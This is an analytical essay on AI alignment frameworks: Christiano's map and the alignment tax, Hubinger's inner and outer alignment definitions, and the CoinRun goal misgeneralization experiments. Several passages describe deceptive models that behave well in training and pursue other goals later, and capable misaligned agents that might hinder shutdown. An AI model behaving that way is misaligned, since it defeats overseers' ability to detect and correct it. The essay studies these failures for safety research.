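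Christiano divided the alignment branch using an idea from economics, the alignment tax. This is the extra money or time that an aligned AI takes, or the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one. He said there may be some tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and the tax is what he gives up if he insists on alignment. The earliest use of the phrase in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from this talk, where Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. In 2017 Yudkowsky had written an Arbital page titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*.

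Competence and alignment have separate boxes, but a developer who spends more on alignment may end up with a weaker product, or with the same product six months after a rival. Shah noticed that Christiano attached a tax only to alignment. Shah guessed that coping with impacts would also need extra work, though perhaps not technical work, and that Christiano had left this off the slide for lack of room.

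LessWrong's wiki entry *alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, a system loses all of its performance when it is aligned, so people must deploy an unaligned system or none at all. The likely case, according to the entry, is somewhere in between.

Suppose that a company can build an unaligned system for $100 million or an aligned one for $130 million, a tax of 30 percent. Either would bring in $150 million. The company would make $50 million from the unaligned system and $20 million from the aligned one. Its managers care somewhat about safety and would give up $10 million for it, but not $30 million, so they build the unaligned system. In general, if w is the extra cost that a developer is willing to bear and t is the tax, the developer builds the aligned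 system when

w ≥ t

Christiano's two boxes are the two ways to make this true. Paying the tax means raising w. The Effective Altruism Forum's *alignment tax* entry counts both persuasion and coordination as ways to do this. Someone might persuade the managers that the danger is real, making them willing to spend the whole $30 million. Or the company and its rivals might sign an agreement with a $25 million penalty for building an unaligned system. The managers would then accept up to $35 million in extra costs, so they would build the aligned system even though nobody's opinion had changed.

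Reducing the tax means lowering t. If researchers find a way to build the aligned system for $108 million, the tax is $8 million, and the managers will pay it without any agreement.

The two approaches can also be combined. Suppose the penalty is only $5 million and research lowers the cost of the aligned system only to $115 million. With the penalty alone, the managers would accept $15 million in extra costs, but the tax would be $30 million. With the research alone, the tax would fall to $15 million, but they would accept only $10 million. With both, the tax would equal the $15 million they would accept, which is just enough. The negotiator and the programmer responsible for these changes would not need to work together.

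Agreements and research face different obstacles, though. An agreement has to cover every developer who could build a dangerous system, because a single company outside it can undercut all the others. A published research result makes safety easier for every company to achieve, including those that would never have signed an agreement. But nobody can schedule a discovery, whereas a government can in principle pass a law by a certain date.

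Early evidence on the size of the tax was encouraging. In a 2021 paper on training language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, Amanda Askell and colleagues wrote that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes". For some products the tax has been negative, because companies needed alignment techniques to sell models like GPT-3. Long Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they wanted an alignment procedure without a tax, because a tax encourages people to use more capable but unaligned models.

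These results concern models whose answers people could mostly judge for themselves, and the tax could rise sharply for tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate. Developers would first have to build and test other AI systems to help with the evaluation, so the tax would take the form of a delay. A developer could avoid this delay by releasing a system that nobody has properly checked.

How much each kind of tax matters also depends on how the AI is used. If a laboratory uses an aligned AI only for its own alignment research, the AI doesn't have to compete with other companies' products, so the laboratory can tolerate somewhat worse performance. A long delay is harder to tolerate, because the rest of the industry keeps making AI more capable in the meantime.

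### Which algorithms to align

Under "reduce the alignment tax", Christiano distinguished between advancing the kinds of AI that are easy to align and finding ways to align the kinds that engineers already build. To illustrate the first approach, he contrasted two ways of building AI. One uses models and inference methods that people understand, so that they can read the system's beliefs about the world and see how it acts on them. The other optimizes opaque black boxes until they perform well. Someone who thinks the readable kind is easier to align can reduce the tax by helping it catch up. Christiano said this view was not very unusual among academics and roughly described MIRI's.

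Working on readable systems is risky if the rest of the industry prefers black boxes. Suppose that a readable system costs $130 million and an equally capable black box costs $100 million. If researchers bring the readable system down to $105 million, the tax falls to 5 percent, provided the black box still costs $100 million. But if thousands of other engineers have meanwhile cut the cost of the black box to $50 million, the tax is 110 percent. Making the black box itself alignable avoids this problem, because every improvement in the black box also improves the aligned version. Christiano chose this approach, which fits his prosaic view that advanced AI would come from familiar methods.

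He then listed three kinds of algorithm that someone might try to align: planning, deduction and learning. Each can be a whole AI system or a component of one.

A planning algorithm compares possible actions and picks the best. It can go wrong because its standard for evaluating actions does not match what people want, which is much the same problem as a badly chosen score in training. It can also go wrong because it uses a mistaken decision theory, a rule for getting from beliefs and goals to a choice. Even an AI with perfect goals might then choose badly in unusual situations, such as a bargain with another AI that can predict what it will do.

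Deduction draws conclusions from premises by fixed rules. Christiano said little about it, except to ask whether some version avoids alignment failures and to suggest that such failures might be more subtle. If every step of a deduction is valid and the conclusion is still bad, the fault must lie with the axioms or rules that people chose. Shah replied that this is still a problem, because the standard argument for worrying about AI is that a system can perfectly maximize the reward people chose and produce a terrible result. People do not know how to translate what they want into a form that an AI will act on, whether its intelligence comes from deduction or from learning. Shah added that a program that only proves theorems is probably safe, but because it takes no high-impact actions, not because it is aligned.

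Christiano mostly thought about learning. Shah pointed out that nothing higher on the map depends on what kind of AI people build, but he was not sure the higher levels make as much sense for AI that isn't based on learning. He thought the map might be less useful for very powerful deductive systems, depending on how they became so powerful. He wanted more research that describes a possible powerful AI concretely and then examines what could go wrong with it, as Hubinger and colleagues had done in *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

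This doubt has some force. The whole tree depends on separating what an AI is trying to do from how well it does it. That distinction is fairly natural for an agent that has learned to pursue something, but it is less clear what "trying" would mean for a machine that derives theorems from axioms. The question is less pressing in practice because the leading systems of the mid-2020s are learned models that plan and reason with abilities they acquired in training. Most work on aligning them therefore falls under learning, and the boxes for planning and deduction describe processes inside a learned model as often as separate programs.

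### Learning from a teacher and going beyond one

For learning algorithms, Christiano used the division between outer and inner alignment. He then divided outer alignment by whether a teacher, usually a person, understands the task well enough to demonstrate it or judge the AI's work. He considered it easier to train an AI for these tasks than for tasks that no available teacher understands.

Suppose a doctor wants an AI to write letters to patients. The AI could imitate thousands of letters the doctor has already written. It could write its own letters and learn from the doctor's ratings. Or it could infer from the doctor's choices what the doctor is trying to achieve (perhaps to be clear without causing alarm) and write letters that serve that purpose. This last method is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a goal from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning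 finds behavior that achieves a given goal. Christiano noted that feedback and inference tend to need less data than imitation, an advantage that grows as the teacher's time becomes more expensive.

In principle, all three methods can produce an AI that writes letters as well as the doctor does, and more cheaply. But it is not clear that any of them is enough if the AI has to design a treatment that the doctor could not have thought of and cannot evaluate. The doctor cannot demonstrate such a treatment, and a high rating would show only that the design looked good to someone who did not understand it.

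An AI that infers the doctor's goals might avoid this limit by pursuing them better than the doctor does. A speaker on a Future of Life Institute podcast explained that this fails if the AI assumes people already pursue their goals perfectly. The AI will then infer goals for which their actual behavior is the best possible, and pursuing those goals will merely reproduce that behavior. For example, if a commuter drives 40 minutes to work because she has never heard of a road that would take 25, an AI that assumes she chose the best route will conclude that she prefers the longer road, and it will take that road too.

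Christiano's map has three ways for an AI to go beyond its teacher. One is extrapolation, in which developers train the AI on tasks that people can check and hope that it behaves equally well on tasks that they can't. If distributional shift made it behave worse on those tasks, nobody would be able to tell.

Another approach, called ambitious value learning, is to infer what the teacher really wants, allowing for mistakes. The AI would have to work out that the commuter wants to get to work quickly and doesn't know about the shorter road. But her driving is equally consistent with knowing about that road and preferring the scenery on the longer one. Behavior alone can't separate preferences from errors, so someone has to supply assumptions about what kinds of errors people make. If those assumptions are wrong, the AI will skillfully pursue the wrong goal, which is the problem outer alignment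 was meant to solve.

Christiano himself worked on building a better teacher, so that methods for learning from a teacher could be used on harder tasks. His main proposal was amplification. A person who cannot answer a hard question may still be able to split it into easier ones, hand those to several copies of an AI, and combine the answers. Developers train a new AI to imitate the group's combined answers, then form a new group from copies of that AI and repeat the process.

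Debate is another proposal for a better teacher. AI systems argue against each other, and a person decides who won. This can work if judging an argument is easier than coming up with one and lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Both proposals extend human judgment instead of replacing it, so they depend on how far it can be extended. Amplification requires that people can break up hard questions without losing something essential, which is doubtful for a question that depends on one unexpected insight. It also requires that the AI stays aligned through every round of training, because an error in an early round may carry over to all the later ones.

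Even a perfect teacher would leave inner alignment unsolved. Christiano mentioned three techniques for it. In adversarial training, developers search for situations where the model behaves badly and add them to its training. For the maze agent that was supposed to find doors, they would add red objects that are not doors. In transparency research, researchers look inside a model to find out what it is doing and why. In verification, they try to prove that a model will behave properly across a range of inputs, including untested ones. Researchers had mostly studied these techniques as ways to make AI systems robust in general, and in 2019 they could only hope that the techniques would also keep a model's goals stable.

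### Where coordination and misuse belong

Policy and coordination work appears in two places on Christiano's map. Developers may need to coordinate to pay the alignment tax, and societies may need to coordinate to cope with the effects of AI even if every system is aligned. Shah pointed this out and added that making people better at coordinating in general would often help with both.

Shah's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse. According to Shah, the concerns about publication gave researchers a chance to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and to coordinate on when not to release models. He counted the first as paying a technical tax and the second as handling impacts. One could just as well classify them the other way around, since a detector helps society cope with a model that already exists, while a company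 that holds back a model gives up some benefit for safety. The example supports Shah's point that coordination is useful on both branches, but it suggests the distinction between them is hard to apply.

Half of the first division inside the alignment branch, getting developers to accept the alignment tax, is a job for lawyers, diplomats and managers. A foundation that thinks of alignment as a kind of computer science, and funds only that, will support work on reducing the tax but neglect this half. A government office that leaves alignment to engineers, and sees its own task as dealing with unemployment or AI weapons, will neglect it too.

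Negotiations about the tax also depend more on engineers than negotiations about impacts do. A treaty that requires aligned systems is of little use until somebody can say how large the tax is and test whether a given system is aligned. If research brings the tax down to zero, negotiations about it will be unnecessary, but negotiations about impacts will still be needed, because perfectly aligned AI systems could help two hostile governments fight a war.

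Misuse is harder to place because the answer depends on who the operator is. Suppose a user asks an AI for help with a poison, and the AI provides it. If the operator is the user, the AI is aligned and competent, and the harm can only belong under coping with impacts. If the operator is the developer, and the developer has forbidden such help, the AI has failed its operator. It may not have been trying to do what the developer wanted, which is an alignment failure, or the user may have fooled it, which is a competence failure. The same conversation could therefore fall under any of the three top-level branches. Christiano's definition refers to an operator, H, but doesn't specify who that is, so anyone using the map to assign responsibility for misuse has to decide that first.

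### How much the map guarantees

The Alignment Newsletter describes the top of the map as a decomposition of "make AI go well". That sounds like a tree of sufficient parts, and in logical notation the claim would be:

(competence ∧ alignment ∧ coping with impacts) → AI goes well

This is probably true, but largely because "coping with impacts" is so broad. If a competent, aligned AI still leads to a bad outcome, one can always say that society failed to cope. Putting every leftover problem in this branch makes the tree complete but doesn't make anyone safer, because nobody can staff the branch or check that its work is finished until somebody lists the problems in it. Dai's worry that helpful AI systems might corrupt human values would have to go there or under competence, and the map doesn't name anyone to work on it in either place.

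Further down, the boxes combine in different ways, but the lines on the slide don't show which way applies. Either paying the tax or reducing it can be enough alone, or the two can be combined. But paying works only if somebody already knows how to build an aligned system. At the maximum tax, nobody does, so people can only agree to do without the AI system.

Planning, deduction and learning are kinds of algorithm, and researchers need to align whichever ones powerful AI systems turn out to use. They don't need a way to align deduction if nobody builds a dangerous deductive system. Methods for aligning all three will not help, though, if somebody builds a powerful AI from a fourth kind of algorithm.

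Outer and inner alignment come closest to being jointly sufficient parts. If the objective captures what the operator wants, and the trained system robustly pursues that objective, then the system is trying to do what the operator wants. This conclusion doesn't follow from either condition alone. Below outer alignment, the ways of building on a teacher are alternatives, so only one needs to work, but in 2019 nobody knew whether any of those for going beyond the teacher would.

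So the map is mostly a sorted list, with arguments in a few places. Christiano said he wanted to show an audience where his own work belongs, and the map is reasonable for that purpose. But it is a poor checklist, because a funder could fund a team for every box, see every team make progress, and still have no grounds for thinking that AI will go well.

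## Hubinger's 2020 diagram of the parts of alignment

Evan Hubinger's diagram covers much less ground than Christiano's map, but its lines have a definite meaning. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, set out to clear up confusion about how to define outer and inner alignment. His arrows are implications: anyone who solves all the problems directly below a box has also solved the problem in the box. The result is a tree of sufficient parts, like the traveler's tree for reaching Paris by noon. As an outline it looks like this:

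- Impact alignment
  - Intent alignment
    - Outer alignment
    - Objective robustness
      - Inner alignment
  - Capability robustness

Every box in the diagram concerns a single AI system or the objective engineers train it on. The diagram leaves out persuasion, treaties and AI's effects on society, which were all on Christiano's map.

### Two ways to fail somewhere new

The split between two kinds of robustness is older than the diagram. Vlad Mikulik (2019) described it in *2-D Robustness*. He, Hubinger and two colleagues had developed the idea while writing *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but could not fit it into the paper. Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity, the difference between a system's scores in familiar and new situations. Mikulik pointed out that a system that breaks can get the same low score as one that keeps its skill but uses it for the wrong objective,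 like the maze agent that sought red things. He thought the competent system was generally more dangerous, since it might, for example, hinder people trying to shut it down.

He therefore gave robustness two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment, which means more robustness is not always good. If a system will pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, its owner may be better off if the system's capabilities fail completely.

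Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes. A commenter, William_S, suggested measuring the capability axis by inferring the reward the system seems to pursue from its behavior in the new situation, training a fresh system on that reward, and counting the training steps until the fresh system does as well. More steps would mean that the original system was more capable. The procedure depends on inferring a goal from behavior, as do several of Hubinger's definitions.

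### The definitions

| Term | What can have it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | An agent | It takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | An agent | If it followed the optimal policy for its behavioral objective, it would be impact aligned with humans |
| Outer alignment | An objective function | Every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned |
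| Objective robustness | An agent | The optimal policy for its behavioral objective is impact aligned with its base objective |
| Capability robustness | An agent | It performs well on its behavioral objective, even in deployment or outside the training distribution |
| Inner alignment | A mesa-optimizer | The optimal policy for its mesa-objective is impact aligned with its base objective |

A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Hubinger used "optimal policy" to describe how an agent would behave if it never made mistakes, so intent alignment means that the agent would do no harm if it pursued its apparent goal flawlessly. His definition replaces the word "trying", which Christiano had trouble with, with the behavioral objective. This is the goal that an observer would recover by applying perfect inverse reinforcement learning to unlimited data about the agent's behavior.

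A mesa-objective, by contrast, is the goal inside the model that guides its search. When one of his co-authors on *Risks from Learned Optimization* asked how literally to take "mesa-optimizer", Hubinger answered that he meant a model whose internal workings actually carry out a search. He thought humans probably count, though not as typical cases, and that a "bag of heuristics" (a collection of rules of thumb) probably does not, unless the rules guide some process of planning.

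The phrase "impact aligned with its base objective" needs some interpretation, since impact alignment otherwise depends on what people would judge to be bad. It presumably means that the policy does nothing that is bad by the standard of the base objective. According to a later critique, *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization*, it is unclear how a standard for choosing among systems could agree with a standard that one system uses to choose among actions. Comparing policies helps a little, because the base objective can at least score the behavior that a mesa-objective would lead to.

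### The three implications

In logical notation, the diagram amounts to:

inner alignment → objective robustness

(outer alignment ∧ objective robustness) → intent alignment

(intent alignment ∧ capability robustness) → impact alignment

The step from inner alignment to objective robustness applies only to mesa-optimizers. If a model searches for ways to reach a goal, its behavior should reveal that goal, so its behavioral objective should match its mesa-objective. If the mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective, the behavioral objective should therefore be aligned with it too.

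To get from there to intent alignment, engineers also need a good base objective. If that objective measures what people care about and the model's apparent goal is in line with it, the apparent goal is also in line with what people care about.

An agent with a good goal can still cause harm by pursuing it badly, so preventing harm also requires capability robustness, the ability to pursue a goal well. Hubinger stressed that a model that is both outer and inner aligned (strictly, an inner aligned model with an outer aligned base objective) is only intent aligned. Many people had assumed that outer and inner alignment made up the whole problem.

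All the arrows in the diagram run one way. A model that does no internal search cannot be inner aligned, but it can still be objective robust and so intent aligned. Failing to achieve inner alignment therefore does not show that the whole task is impossible.

If an AI does something terrible, then at least one of outer alignment, objective robustness and capability robustness must have failed, because the three together would have prevented it. Someone investigating the incident would still have to find out which.

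### A maze with a red arrow

In a variant of the maze with red doors, the base objective gives the agent a point for reaching the exit, which is exactly what the owner wants. A red arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The owner then puts the agent in a maze where the arrow is at a dead end and the exit is unmarked.

The agent takes the shortest route to the red arrow, which is at a dead end, and stops there. This is a failure of objective robustness. The agent's behavioral objective is to reach the arrow, and even perfect pursuit of that goal scores nothing, so the agent is not intent aligned. Outer alignment did not fail, because nothing was wrong with the base objective. Capability robustness did not fail either, because the agent pursued its own goal efficiently.

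Whether inner alignment has also failed depends on how the agent chose its route. If it compared possible routes and picked one that ended at an arrow, it is a mesa-optimizer with the wrong mesa-objective. If it only follows a rule such as "turn toward anything red", there is no mesa-optimizer, and the failure belongs in the box above inner alignment. The owner would see the same walk in both cases, so someone has to look inside the model to tell whether the failure belongs in the diagram's lowest box.

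Small changes to the story put the failure in a different part of the diagram. An agent that heads for the unmarked exit but gets stuck because it has never met a curved wall has the right goal but lacks capability robustness. If the engineers had given the point for touching the arrow instead of for reaching the exit, the agent under the arrow would be doing what its training rewarded, and the failure would be one of outer alignment.

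With that faulty score, an agent might also learn by luck to look for exits. It would fail objective robustness because it would not be pursuing its base objective, and the base objective itself would be wrong. But the two errors would cancel, and the agent would lead the owner out of the maze. It would be intent aligned even though both parts below intent alignment had failed.

An agent that seeks arrows would presumably count as objective robust if every maze it ever entered had the arrow at the exit, because the definition compares the effects of policies and does not require identical goals. Objective robustness therefore depends partly on the environments the agent will encounter, which its engineers may not know.

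### Paperclips, deception and spilled soup

Hubinger classified the standard example of training a model to maximize paperclips as an outer alignment failure, because no amount of data would make that a good objective. An AI that fills the world with paperclips can also result from a failure of objective robustness. For example, engineers might train a model to run a stationery shop as its owner would wish, which is a fine base objective, and end up with a model that cares only about paperclips.

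The other example is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger called this an inner alignment failure if deception requires a mesa-optimizer, and an objective robustness failure if it does not. It can't be a capability robustness failure, because the model is trying to do the wrong thing. He also held that deception is never an outer alignment problem, because outer alignment concerns only models that perform optimally on all the data they meet. A deceptive model has to act against its base objective at some point for the deception to matter. But a model could answer every question correctly while breaking into the computer it runs on, so the argument works only if such side effects count as part of the model's output.

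When a model has a good goal but pursues it incompetently, the failure fits best under capability robustness. For example, a care robot whose goal is to bring patients hot soup safely might have learned to walk on hard floors, then trip on a carpet and scald a patient. The robot is intent aligned because it would have done no harm if it had walked perfectly, but it is not impact aligned. In Christiano's 2018 terminology, it is aligned but incompetent.

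### The version centered on robustness

Hubinger first put a second diagram in a footnote, then moved it into the main text because he thought it was useful. It uses the same definitions and gives robustness as a whole its own box. An agent is robust if it performs well on its base objective even in deployment or in situations unlike its training.

- Impact alignment
  - Outer alignment
  - Robustness
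    - Objective robustness
      - Inner alignment
    - Capability robustness

Hubinger considered the two versions equivalent, but they group the parts differently. The earlier version puts objective robustness beside outer alignment, since both help determine what the AI is trying to do. The later version puts it beside capability robustness, since both concern what happens in new situations, and no longer has a box for intent alignment.

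The choice could matter to an institution that organizes its teams by the diagram. If intent alignment is a box, the people who write training scores would work alongside those who study how goals change outside training. If the box is robustness instead, one team would handle every failure in a new situation, whether of the agent's goal or its skill. This would suit machine-learning researchers, who were already studying robustness in general. But the team might judge its progress by one average score and so miss Mikulik's distinction between an agent that gets lost and one that competently goes to the wrong place.

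Other researchers wanted a diagram with fewer parts. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a post from July 2021, proposed defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective, so that outer and inner alignment would lead to it directly. This would remove objective robustness from the tree, which the post called "a bit of a shame". A commenter on Hubinger's post thought that objective robustness was never a separate concept. In the commenter's view, if one treats the human engineer as an optimizer who builds an agent to do the work, then the agent is the mesa-optimizer, and objective robustness is inner alignment between engineer and agent. Hubinger accepted this as a valid view but didn't find it helpful to think of a model as a subagent of gradient descent, because gradient descent isn't really trying to do anything. The commenter replied that the point was also meant to cover other kinds of optimizer.

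### Goals that are safe only in weak hands

Comments on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* led to two changes in its definition of intent alignment. In the original wording, an agent was intent aligned if its behavioral objective was aligned with humans. One commenter asked what this meant, because Hubinger had explained what it means for an agent to be aligned, but not an objective. For example, a weak robot whose goal is to beat you at chess looks for good moves, but a much stronger robot with the same goal might figure out how to drug your tea. Whether the goal seems aligned depends on which robot we judge it by.

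Hubinger first rewrote the definition to refer to outer alignment. The commenter noticed that this was circular, because he had defined outer alignment in terms of intent alignment. Hubinger then referred to the optimal policy instead. The commenter took this to mean that an arbitrarily powerful agent could pursue the objective to arbitrary extremes without doing anything people would judge bad.

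On this reading, the weak chess robot is impact aligned, because it only plays chess, but it is not intent aligned. This is another case where an AI is impact aligned although one part of alignment has failed. The strict test makes sense if you expect AI to become much more powerful, because an AI may keep its goal as its abilities grow. But what counts as "optimal" still depends on which actions are available. Winning is a safe objective if the robot can only make legal chess moves, but not if it can also reach the teapot.

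### Perfect scores from memory

The definition of outer alignment refers to infinite data, and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked what distribution the data came from. Hubinger added a footnote saying he meant that the model gets the best possible score on every piece of data it ever encounters. Ngo thought this should be every piece it *could* encounter, because a model only encounters a finite number of inputs, so one that had memorized the right answers would meet the definition. Hubinger kept his wording because "could" includes situations that never happen, which makes the condition harder to define and stronger than he needed.

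A commenter who signed as Jack R was not sure that this answered Ngo. The commenter imagined a model that will only ever receive 1,000 questions and contains a table of the 1,000 right answers. Such a model would score perfectly but hardly seems to be pursuing what people want. Outer alignment requires all optimal models to be intent aligned, so if this one is not, no objective function can be outer aligned.

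One could argue that the table is harmless because it has the right answer to every question anyone will actually ask it, during or after training. This defense preserves the definition, but it makes an objective's outer alignment depend on every input its models will ever receive, and engineers have to choose the objective before they know what those inputs will be.

For agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards, Hubinger's footnote refers to the best policy in the environment the agent actually experiences. Ngo asked whether this meant the environment in training or in deployment. Hubinger said deployment, but conceded that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world. For example, a reward for reaching the exit of a maze has no clear meaning in an open field. In such situations, he wrote, the concept of outer alignment starts to break down.

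### The well-meaning researcher, and "optimal" against "well"

A commenter who wanted mathematical notation in the post raised a more serious objection, about a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds an unaligned AI that transforms the world. The researcher seems to be intent aligned but is plainly not impact aligned, so by the diagram's logic capability robustness must have failed. The commenter could not say in what sense it had. This mistake is the worst on Christiano's list of errors that an aligned assistant might make. His definition can accommodate it because it doesn't cover consequences, but Hubinger's diagram does, and the researcher seems to fit none of its branches.

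The trouble comes from the wording of the definitions. Intent alignment is about the *optimal* policy for the agent's objective, while capability robustness only requires the agent to perform *well*. Together they are supposed to imply that the agent takes no bad actions at all. But an agent that performs well without being perfect may go wrong in the few cases that matter, as when the researcher may have made thousands of good decisions and one disastrous one.

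The gap can be large. Suppose a delivery robot pursues an objective that gives one point for each of 10,000 parcels a year and subtracts 100 points for injuring someone. The optimal policy is to deliver every parcel and injure nobody, so the robot is intent aligned. But it could perform well, scoring 99 percent of the maximum, and still injure one person each year while delivering every parcel.

Now raise the penalty for an injury to 100,000 points. The optimal policy is the same as before, but a score of 99 percent now allows at most one injury in 1,000 years on average. In general, if the agent falls ε points short of the best possible score, and each harmful act costs at least C points that nothing else can make up, then

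average number of harmful acts ≤ ε / C

So the objective must both have a harmless optimal policy and penalize harm heavily enough that an agent performing well will almost never cause it. Hubinger's definitions don't require the second condition. One could instead define "well" as "well enough to take no bad actions". That would make the implication true by definition, but nobody could then confirm capability robustness without first confirming impact alignment, which was the problem to be solved.

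The step below has a similar gap. Outer alignment covers only models that perform *optimally* on the base objective, while objective robustness ensures only that the model's goal leads to nothing *bad* under the base objective. A model whose goal is merely acceptable under the base objective can therefore satisfy objective robustness without being covered by outer alignment.

The same commenter doubted that any agent can perform well in new situations unless those situations are limited in some way. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats the others across all possible problems. The commenter guessed that a capability-robust agent must either keep learning after deployment or notice when it is somewhere unfamiliar and fail gracefully. The care robot could have failed gracefully by stopping at the edge of the carpet.

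### Whether goals and skills come apart

Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for his newsletter, welcomed the clear definitions but used the terms differently. He expected performance to improve smoothly as models got more computing power, data and capacity, with no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. He therefore preferred not to separate the two as much as Hubinger did.

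As an example of what he might mean, suppose engineers test the maze agent in 100 mazes where the arrow and the exit are in different places. The agent goes to the arrow in 90 of them after a little varied training, in 40 after more, and in five after a great deal. At 40, the agent could be described as having a partly wrong goal, or as having the right goal but being bad at recognizing exits. The results fit both descriptions equally well, and more training helps in either case.

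Inferring goals from behavior makes this worse, because an observer can't tell preferences from errors by behavior alone, as with the commuter on the longer road. An observer who assumes there are no errors must conclude that the care robot wanted to scald the patient, and under that assumption capability robustness can never fail. An observer who allows for errors has to decide what counts as one, which already requires separating goals from skills, as the definitions were supposed to do.

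In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, a commenter who had worked on robot planning agreed that there is no very principled way to separate a biased agent's preferences from its abilities, but thought that abandoning the distinction went too far. Some robots search for a plan that scores well on a handwritten reward function. They often do badly in unfamiliar situations because the search is too hard for them, and it is more natural to call this a failure of capability. People can also often tell incompetence from bad intentions in one another, and researchers can test a model by changing its instructions or training it a little more. The commenter thought the distinction was useful in practice because failures of skill may disappear as models grow, while failures of alignment may get worse.

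This seems the better view for deciding what to work on, even if Shah is right that the boundary is blurred, because an agent under the arrow and an agent stuck at a curved wall need different fixes. Experiments in a video game called CoinRun later produced this difference on purpose. But a blurred boundary weakens the diagram logically, because each part must be definite enough for people to say whether it holds.

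### What "alignment" now includes

In 2018 Christiano used "alignment" for what an AI is trying to do, and in 2019 he gave competence a separate box beside it. Hubinger put "(impact) alignment" at the top of his diagram and defined it by what the AI actually does. He divided it into intent alignment, which is Christiano's sense of the word, and capability robustness, so alignment now includes some of what Christiano had called competence.

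Impact alignment includes only some kinds of competence, because it requires an AI to avoid doing harm but not to be useful. An AI meant to help run a hospital would be impact aligned even if it never did anything, provided nobody's safety depended on it. An AI that treated patients would have to know when a treatment might kill somebody in order to be impact aligned, but the rest of the medical knowledge it needed would still count as competence.

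This changes whose work counts as alignment. One of Wei Dai's problems, defending people's values against manipulation, moves from competence into alignment whenever a failure leads the AI to do something people would judge to be bad. The care robot's trouble with carpets moves under the same condition, so an engineer who improves the robot's balance is working on a part of alignment. Christiano had wanted a narrow definition partly to exclude such work.

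Hubinger's definition also leaves open whose judgment counts when it refers to actions that "we would judge to be bad". For an agent in a maze, the owner's judgment is enough. But if two hostile armies each have an AI that carries out its orders perfectly, each side will judge the other's AI to be dangerous, and the diagram has no box for that disagreement.

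## The CoinRun experiment on skills and goals

Hubinger's diagram works only if an AI's goals and skills can fail separately, which Shah doubted. Researchers can test this by training an agent, changing its surroundings, and seeing whether it gets lost or goes competently to the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to produce the second kind of failure on purpose, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The group included Jack Koch, who redrew Christiano's tree, and David Krueger. They originally called this failure an objective robustness failure, following Hubinger, but later adopted Shah's name, "goal misgeneralization".

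### A coin that moved

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated many different levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few routes, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places the agent could reach.

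The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It showed capability robustness but not objective robustness. Outer alignment was not the problem, because the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so.

An agent running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident, which makes the size of the failure easy to misjudge. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that tested a possible remedy, an ordinary agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental contact, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the coin less often than such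 an agent would, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

They then trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving it in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah and another group of colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and spread the coins over the last 20 percent of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

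A few levels can make such a difference because in all the others, as in the mazes with red doors, the agent earns the same points whether it pursues the right goal or the wrong one. An engineer who mistook the failure for a lack of skill might have added more enemies or harder jumps, and the agent would have become more skilled but still run past the coin.

Some wrong goals are harder to train away. In a maze game based on a suggestion by Hubinger, the researchers trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

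### Keys, walls and the missing mesa-optimizer

In another of the games, the agent earns points only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It had apparently learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, rather than as a means of opening chests.

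Sometimes the agent noticed the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the game trying to collect them. This could come from the same wrong goal, but the agent also seems to have mistaken a picture of its inventory for objects in the maze, which is a failure of skill. The behavior is therefore hard to classify, even though the game was designed to isolate one kind of failure.

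Langosco and colleagues stated that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. As with the agent that followed the red arrow, a planned route and a simple habit would look the same. The CoinRun failure is therefore a failure of objective robustness, and it may or may not also be an inner alignment failure in Hubinger's strict sense.

The agent's two learned components make it even harder to identify a single inner goal. The actor chose the agent's moves, and the critic estimated how many points a situation would lead to. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there and kept going right, away from the place the critic rated highest. Instead of getting the coin, the actor's apparent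 goal was to move right and the critic's was to reach the wall.

The researchers also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares two explanations of the path that a system takes. One is that the system is an agent pursuing some goal R, and the other is that it is a device d, which follows a fixed rule without pursuing anything:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | agent pursuing R) × P(R)

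P(path | device) = Σ P(path | device d) × P(d)

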